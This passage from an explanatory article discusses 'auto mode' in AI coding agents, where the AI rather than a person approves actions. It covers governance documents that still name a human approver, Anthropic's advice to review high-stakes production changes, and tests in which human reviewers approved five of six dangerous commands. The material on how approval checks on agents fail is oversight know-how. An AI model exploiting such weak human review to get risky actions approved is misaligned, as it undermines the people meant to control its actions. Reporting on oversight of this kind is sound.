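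Companies may also need a named person for reasons unrelated to catch rates, as banks do for their auditors. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, said in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that most governance documents still name a human as the approver, although the AI approves actions when auto mode is on. If such a company accepts the new default without changing the document, its records will show a person approving actions that no person checked.

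In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those reviews may improve once the routine prompts are gone. The testers did best early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, though even then they approved five out of six dangerous commands. An engineer who gets one request a day, with the plan and likely consequences attached, has a much better chance of noticing a bad one, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of that arrangement.
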